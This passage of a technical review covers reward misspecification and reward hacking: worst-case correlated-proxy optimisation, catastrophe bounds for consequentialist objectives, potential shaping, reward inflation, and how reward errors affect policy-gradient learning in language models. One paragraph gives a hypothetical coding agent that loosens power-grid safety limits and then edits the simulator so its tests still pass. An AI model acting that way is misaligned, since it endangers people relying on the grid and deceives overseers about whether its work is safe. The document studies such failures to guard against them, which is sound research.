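| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up worse than the reference policy. Penalising changes in occupancy improved on the reference policy in all the tasks, but penalising changes in actions had almost no effect in the pandemic and insulin tasks. For the language model, the two penalties are equivalent, so the small difference between their results comes only from the divergence used.

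The results probably overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers chose each weight by looking at the true return, which a designer normally can't do. Staying close to the reference policy also limits performance. In the pandemic task, an agent trained on the true reward reached −2.65, far better than any penalised agent.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

The lower bound isn't as high as it could be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. If b is the proxy gain divided by σ̂, the smallest possible true gain, divided by σ, is

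r b − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − b²)

The earlier bound assumes that the whole change in behaviour could exploit the error. But part of the change raises the proxy, which contributes r times the proxy gain to true reward. Only the remainder, χ² − b², can lower true reward. For the student who cuts idling to 5 per cent, accounting for this increases the guaranteed gain in learning from 0.86 to 1.27, close to the actual 1.3.

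Liu and colleagues train an agent to maximise this worst case. On the same five tasks, its worst-case return was higher than with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected given that it was trained for this, and its true return remained competitive. A somewhat broader test used 1,000 randomly chosen rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had a higher average return and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

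Part of the improvement came from better estimation. The earlier method updated its second network too little, so the agent still visited states that the reference policy never reached. More updates made those visits much rarer and improved the earlier method too.

A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. It also shows which feature weights would make the policy perform worst, so a designer can see where to improve the proxy. When the true reward included features that were missing in training, this version lost much of its advantage, but the general version was hardly affected.

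Both versions leave two problems unsolved. Nobody has a principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown, and Liu and colleagues tried several values before settling on ones from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The correlation also does not cover states the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The evaluation left out runs that entered such states and reported separately how much time each policy spent in them.

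### When full optimisation is worse than none

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues compare a capable agent with one that knows nothing. In their model, the reward depends only on which of a set of possible outcomes occurs, not on how the agent brought it about. They define a catastrophe using two baselines.

The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and stays down, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is much lower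 than the contemporary value, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between them.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which an incompetent agent couldn't do.

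A safe proxy must carry at least (1/p) × D bits of information, where p again measures how reliably a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome. The safety threshold enters through D, which is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the other's is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

A simple case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy has to give a safe outcome the highest reward in a large share of the groups. This takes at least D bits per group on average, or a million times D in total.

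Marklund and colleagues' second theorem concerns agents with limited capability, which they model with a KL penalty for departing from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. They prove that, for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some penalty give a better expected result than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of those uninformed policies may really be better than others.

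The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Weak optimisation shifts probability slightly towards policies with high proxy reward. Because the noise is unrelated to how good a policy is, this shift is on average towards better policies. If the information bound is larger than the budget, fully optimising the same proxy would be catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law, since the best level of capability lies between zero and unlimited.

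This theorem shows that a useful level of capability exists but not how to find it. The gain may be tiny, because it is initially proportional to how strongly the proxy reflects the true reward. The proof also assumes unusually convenient noise. A proxy whose errors systematically favour bad policies could make even weak optimisation harmful.

### How far the catastrophe result reaches

Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. Their assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent makes this doubtful, as do several of their other assumptions.

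The bound assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve. People's preferences did not form independently in this way, and many of the outcomes they value resemble the present world, which is evidently achievable. A proxy that penalises large departures from the present could therefore identify many safe, achievable outcomes with little information, although it may be hard to write such a penalty without loopholes.

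In the model, the proxy carries no information about the environment beyond what the true reward carries. But a designer who knows roughly what the agent will be able to do has far fewer possibilities to plan for. In the example with a million groups, knowing the right group in advance would reduce the requirement from a million times D to D.

The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises the proxy perfectly. Developers normally stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model would behave as if it were still maximising the reward. The theorem does not cover rewards that judge actions as well as outcomes, such as a reward for imitating people.

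Finally, the designer must choose the final proxy before the agent learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues say that updating the reward during use should work better, since people can correct what they see and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Karwowski and colleagues prove such a result for finite MDPs. When their stopping rule would halt the agent, the agent instead requests a more accurate proxy and continues. If repeated requests shrink the bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward towards zero, the agent reaches the best policy for the true reward after finitely many requests. The method depends on a source that can keep improving the proxy and reliably report how wrong it still is.

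## How the reward affects the speed and path of learning

Two reward functions can have the same best policy and still lead an agent to it at very different speeds. An agent that stops learning early may end up with a different policy under each.

Potential shaping can change the policy of an agent that stops learning early, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the two-state example, the best policy is to stay, with or without a potential of 5 on B. After one sweep of value iteration from zero, the original rewards give values of 1 for staying and 0 for going, while the shaped rewards give 1 and 4.5. An agent that stopped there would stay under the original rewards but go under the shaped ones. After the second sweep, the shaped values are 5.05 for staying and 5.04 for going, so the agent stays, as it does after every later sweep.

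### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For Q-learning, potential shaping is equivalent to starting from a different table, as Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003. To see why, compare an agent that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but whose entries for each state s start out higher by Φ(s). If both take action a in state s and arrive in s′, their targets are

- shaped rewards: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
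- original rewards: r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)]

where Q is the table of the agent with shaped rewards. The targets differ by Φ(s), so after the update the two entries still differ by exactly Φ(s). All entries for a state differ by the same amount, so the differences between actions are the same in both tables. The two agents therefore explore in the same way and learn the same policies at the same speed, provided that their choices depend only on those differences.

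With a step size of 0.1, an agent that learns from the shaped rewards and starts with a table of zeros receives a reward of 0.6 in B and raises that entry to 0.06. An agent that learns from the original rewards and starts with an entry of 5 for B has a target of 1.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.6, so its entry rises to 5.06, also an increase of 0.06. This equivalence fails if the potential changes during learning.

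Shaping thus helps in the same way as a good initial estimate of the values, and the best estimate is the optimal value function V∗. With Φ = V∗, the average shaped reward is the optimal advantage, Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), which is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake from the immediate reward, without waiting for its consequences.

In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) call V∗ the optimal potential for learning efficiency. They prove only that it makes mistakes visible immediately, and they give no bound on learning time. A designer who knew V∗ would have little left to learn, so Zou and colleagues propose estimating it from similar tasks, such as other mazes, and using the estimate as the potential in a new task.

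### Matching the potential to the table

Potential-based shaping can fail even with the optimal value function V∗ as the potential if the agent's initial Q-values don't suit it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used this potential to train agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid. An agent with Q-values initialized to 0 learned quickly, but agents with Q-values initialized to 1 or −1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps.

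The first update of each entry explains the difference. If every entry starts at q, the first target for an action is its shaped reward plus γq, so the entry rises only if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)q

With q = 1, even the correct actions have too low a reward, so their entries fall and the agent keeps switching to untried actions. With q = −1, actions that are only slightly wrong have a high enough reward, so the agent repeats whichever of them it tries first.

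Müller and Kudenko solve this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which shifts the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. If the usual reward per step is r, the shift should be (1 − γ)q − r. The agent then favours a move if and only if the original shaping bonus for it is positive.

An experiment tested this on a grid with two rewards that have the same best policy. One reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the other was −1 for every step. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. With the goal reward, only agents with the calculated shift learned the best policy within 250,000 steps.

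With the reward of −1 per step, the calculated shift worked in some of the five runs, but in others the agent didn't learn the task at all. A terminal state must have a potential of zero, so the last move of an episode gets a different shift from the others. With γ = 0.95 and table values that start at zero, the constant potential adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere, even when a time limit ends it. Some agents kept returning to a place where the time limit had once stopped them.

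The shift also affected deep Q-networks. In the cart-pole task, where the reward is 1 per step, the networks learned faster with a shift of zero or below than without shaping, while a positive shift almost completely prevented learning. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the reward is −1 per step. The networks reliably solved this task only with shifts of 0 and 1, and the calculated value of 1 gave the best policies. Each result is an average over ten runs.

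Discounting can also turn the bonus for a small improvement into a penalty. At γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 10 to 11 gives 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. Müller and Kudenko therefore used potentials that grow exponentially, so that each step towards the goal raises the potential enough to give a positive bonus.

### The scale of the reward

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the optimal policy. In tabular Q-learning with all values initialized to zero, it also multiplies every Q-value by that constant throughout training, so an agent that usually takes the action with the highest Q-value behaves exactly as before. With a neural network, the scale matters more because larger rewards produce larger updates.

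In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study the effect of increasing the reward scale during training. They multiply each new reward by a factor that grows by, for example, 2 per cent every 100,000 steps. The agent trains repeatedly on stored experiences, whose rewards keep the scale they had when they were collected. Recent experiences therefore have more influence than old ones.

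On 30 Atari games, with eight runs each, inflating rewards by 2 per cent per period raised the average score of deep Q-networks from 219.5 to 244.8, on a scale where 100 is human performance. By the end of these 10-million-step runs, the rewards were about seven times their original scale. On eight simulated robot tasks, soft actor-critic, an algorithm with an entropy bonus, had a combined score (from 0 to 100) of 68.6 without inflation, 81.3 with 2 per cent inflation, 46.6 with 10 per cent, and 36.8 when rewards shrank by 2 per cent per period. TD3, which has no entropy bonus, improved less with inflation.

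The reason for the gains is not clear. Inflation reduced the share of dormant neurons, which always output zero and contribute little to learning. But the share fell most with 10 per cent inflation, which gave worse scores than no inflation, and other methods that reduced the share further didn't consistently help.

Inflation also had benefits and costs in tabular Q-learning, which has no neurons. On FrozenLake, a grid with slippery ice and holes, the success rate rose from 48 per cent without inflation to 58 per cent when the rewards doubled every 100,000 steps. In another version, an easily reached goal gave a reward of 0.25 and a distant one gave 1. Without inflation, 19 per cent of the 32 runs ended with a policy that mostly went to the poorer goal, compared with all of them with doubling. When random exploration was reduced more slowly, that share fell to zero without inflation but only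 to 97 per cent with doubling.

Doubling can cause this because old table entries keep their old scale. After 200,000 steps, a new reward of 0.25 counts as much as a reward of 1 did at the start.

Each reward function in the sequence has the same best policy, but a mixture of them may have a different one. In the two-state example, suppose the stored rewards for staying are 100,000 steps older than those for B, and rewards inflated by 2 per cent over that time. The reward in B is then 1.122 instead of 1.1. Going to B is worth about 10.1 and always staying is worth 10, so an agent that trains on these records learns to go to B.

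Under permanent inflation, the Q-values generally have no finite limit. Lee and colleagues point out that the greedy policy can still converge, since a common scale doesn't affect the order of the actions. If inflation stops and the old experiences leave the store, the usual convergence theorem applies again, and the table converges to the optimal Q-values times the final factor. When inflation fades gradually, the table converges to the same limit only if the factor approaches a finite number and the remaining changes in scale shrink fast enough.

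### Policy gradient and when it converges

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of Q-values. Most reinforcement learning of language models uses them. In the simplest case, the agent makes a single choice and has one parameter θₐ for each action a. The softmax policy is

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

and the average reward is J = Σₐ π(a) r(a). Raising θₐ increases the probability of a and reduces that of every other action in proportion to its current probability. The effect on the average reward is therefore

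∂J/∂θₐ = π(a) [r(a) − J]

An action's parameter rises if the action's reward r(a) is above the current average J. The rate depends on how far above average the reward is and on how likely the action already is. In a longer task, the action's Q-value replaces r(a), the state's value replaces J, and the rate is also multiplied by the discounted number of visits to the state.

An agent can estimate the policy gradient from the actions it samples and the rewards it receives, without knowing the reward function. With exact gradients, multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying the step size by c. Potential shaping doesn't change the exact gradient, because it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. It can only affect how noisy the sampled estimates are.

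The average reward isn't a concave function of the parameters, so following the gradient could end at a policy that isn't the best. For finite processes with discounting, Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient converges to the best return. The proof assumes exact gradients, a small enough step size, and a positive chance of starting in every state. In some processes, though, convergence takes exponentially many steps.

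Language models are usually trained without discounting, so these theorems don't apply to them. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) shows that without discounting, a small change in a policy can make its value jump. Suppose an agent can stay in a state forever for a total reward of 0 or leave for a reward of −1. A policy that always stays is worth 0, but a policy with even a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving at each step will eventually leave, so it is worth −1. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so it can never be worth more than −1.

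Without discounting, an agent that chooses actions by their optimal Q-values may wait forever instead of collecting a reward. If it can collect a reward of 1 now or wait without penalty, both actions have an optimal Q-value of 1, because it can always collect the reward later.

Lee and Ryu consider only policies that give every action a positive probability. Under every such policy, the agent eventually leaves the same set of states for good. If every policy's total reward is finite, the states the agent keeps returning to must contribute nothing to that total, so only visits to the states it leaves need to be counted in the gradient.

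Natural policy gradient provably converges without discounting. Each update multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ^π(s, a)), where η is the step size, and rescales. The return converges to the best value that policies giving every action a positive probability can approach. If no reward is negative, this equals the best return of any policy. After k updates with a constant step size, the shortfall from this limit is at most of the order of 1/k. With suitably growing step sizes, it shrinks exponentially. Whether ordinary softmax policy gradient also converges without discounting is still open.

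### Why a mediocre answer can stall learning

The factor π(a) in the gradient strongly favors actions the policy already takes often. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time, even with the true reward and exact gradients.

Here is a version of their example with three outputs. The best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 per cent. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50 per cent, and a bad one has a reward of −1 and a probability of 45 per cent. The average reward is 0, so the parameters start to change at these rates:

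- best: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- mediocre: 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40
- bad: 0.45 × (−1) = −0.45

The mediocre output's parameter rises eight times as fast as the best output's. As the mediocre output becomes more common, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the best output's lead over the average shrinks toward 0.2. The best output also becomes less likely, so its parameter now rises very slowly.

If a proxy wrongly assigns the mediocre output a reward of −1, the average proxy reward starts at −0.9, and only the best output scores above it. The table compares training on the two rewards with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1. Both columns of averages show the true reward.

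| Steps | Chance of best output, trained on true reward | Average true reward | Chance of best output, trained on wrong reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 50 | 3% | 0.67 | 14% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.74 | 76% | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.80 | 99.6% | 1.00 |

Both rewards have the same best policy, but they differ in how quickly training reaches it. Training on the wrong reward makes the best output more likely than not after about 80 steps, while training on the true reward takes more than 5,000. For the first 100 steps, however, training on the true reward gives better results, so the better reward to train on depends on when training stops.

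Shang and colleagues prove a general version for outputs whose parameters are independent. Let p be the starting probability of the best output. If p is small enough and the mediocre output is much more likely, the time to get close to the best return is at least of the order of p^(−14/13) with the true reward, and at most of the order of 1/p with the wrong one. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but making p a thousand times smaller increases their proven ratio by only about 70 per cent. In the example, p is 5 per cent, which is too large for the theorem to apply, but the delay is already severe.

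Earlier work linked slow policy gradient learning to rewards that vary little across the outputs a model produces. Low variance isn't the initial cause here, because the variance starts at 0.82 under the true reward and only 0.19 under the wrong one. The variance under the true reward drops sharply later, once the model produces the mediocre output almost every time.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

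Shang and colleagues use this analysis to classify reward errors by their effect on learning. Giving a low reward to a common, mediocre output is a beneficial error, as in the example.

The opposite error is harmful. Suppose the middle output is really worth −1 and the proxy gives it 0.8. The proxy still ranks the best output first, so a fully optimised policy would have no regret. But the agent gets stuck on the middle output, and after 1,000 steps its average true reward is −0.98, compared with 0.99 under the correct reward. A more familiar harmful error is giving a bad output a higher reward than the best one, which makes the bad output the target of optimisation.

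An error in an output's reward is usually harmless if the wrong reward is below the average reward at the start of training. With exact gradients and small steps, the average never falls, so the output stays below average and loses probability. For example, if the proxy gives the bad output −0.5 instead of −1, the starting average is 0.225 and the agent still learns to avoid that output. The error is harmful if the output is actually the best one, because the agent then learns to avoid it.

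Errors about very rare outputs are also benign for a limited time, since the gradient multiplies each error by the output's probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the policies trained on the true and proxy rewards stay close if these outputs are rare enough at the start. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 percentage point over 80 training steps in the three-output setting, their bound requires a starting probability below 10⁻³⁶. With much longer training, a rare output with the highest proxy reward can still come to dominate, as the best output eventually does in the example.

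So far, each output has had its own parameter. In a linear softmax policy, outputs share parameters through their features, so raising the probability of one output also affects similar ones. If the features of the mediocre and best outputs point in opposing directions, learning the mediocre output further lowers the probability of the best one, and the agent may never reach it. If the features are similar, learning the mediocre output helps the agent reach the best one, and if they are very similar, rewarding the mediocre output may be necessary.

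### Choosing a reward model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that does not count a wrong ranking against the reward model if the worse answer scores below the average score of the language model's own answers to that prompt, because training is then unlikely to make that answer more common.

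The experiments trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models and three runs for each combination. A separate reward model served as the true reward. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy, 86.4 per cent, raised the true reward by 0.278. The one with the highest harm-aware accuracy raised it by 0.374, the largest gain of the 13. The same two reward models ranked highest for the 1-billion-parameter version, with gains of 0.376 and 0.457.

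The harm-aware measure generally predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable answers didn't consistently help. When the comparisons came from a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts, all versions of the measure predicted the gains much worse.

One reward model had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8 per cent for both Llama models, but training with it raised the larger model's true reward by 0.220 and lowered the smaller model's by 1.945. To predict both results, a measure would have to take into account the model being trained.

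### Partial credit

Designers face a similar choice when an answer has to meet several requirements. Partial credit gives the agent something to learn from, but it can also cause learning to stall at half-correct answers.

Shang and colleagues compared two rewards after adding two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 prompts. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, while the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps and repeated the experiment with two other small models.

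When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

The advantage of the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the main experiment, this reward succeeded in only about half the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither instruction. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit taught both and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The researchers chose which pairs to report as representative, so the results don't indicate how common each outcome is.

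Sampling explains much of this unreliability. The theory assumes exact gradients, so even an output with a probability of one in a million contributes to every update. A real agent learns about an output only when it samples that output. If it never produces a fully correct answer, the all-or-nothing reward is always 0 and the agent learns nothing. Other researchers have succeeded by giving partial credit first and switching to the all-or-nothing reward later.

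The theory also covers only linear softmax policies trained on a single prompt, whereas a language model is a neural network in which training on one prompt affects the answers to others. In small simulations with sampled gradients, mediocre outputs still delayed learning. Shang and colleagues leave longer tasks, such as multi-turn conversations, to future work.
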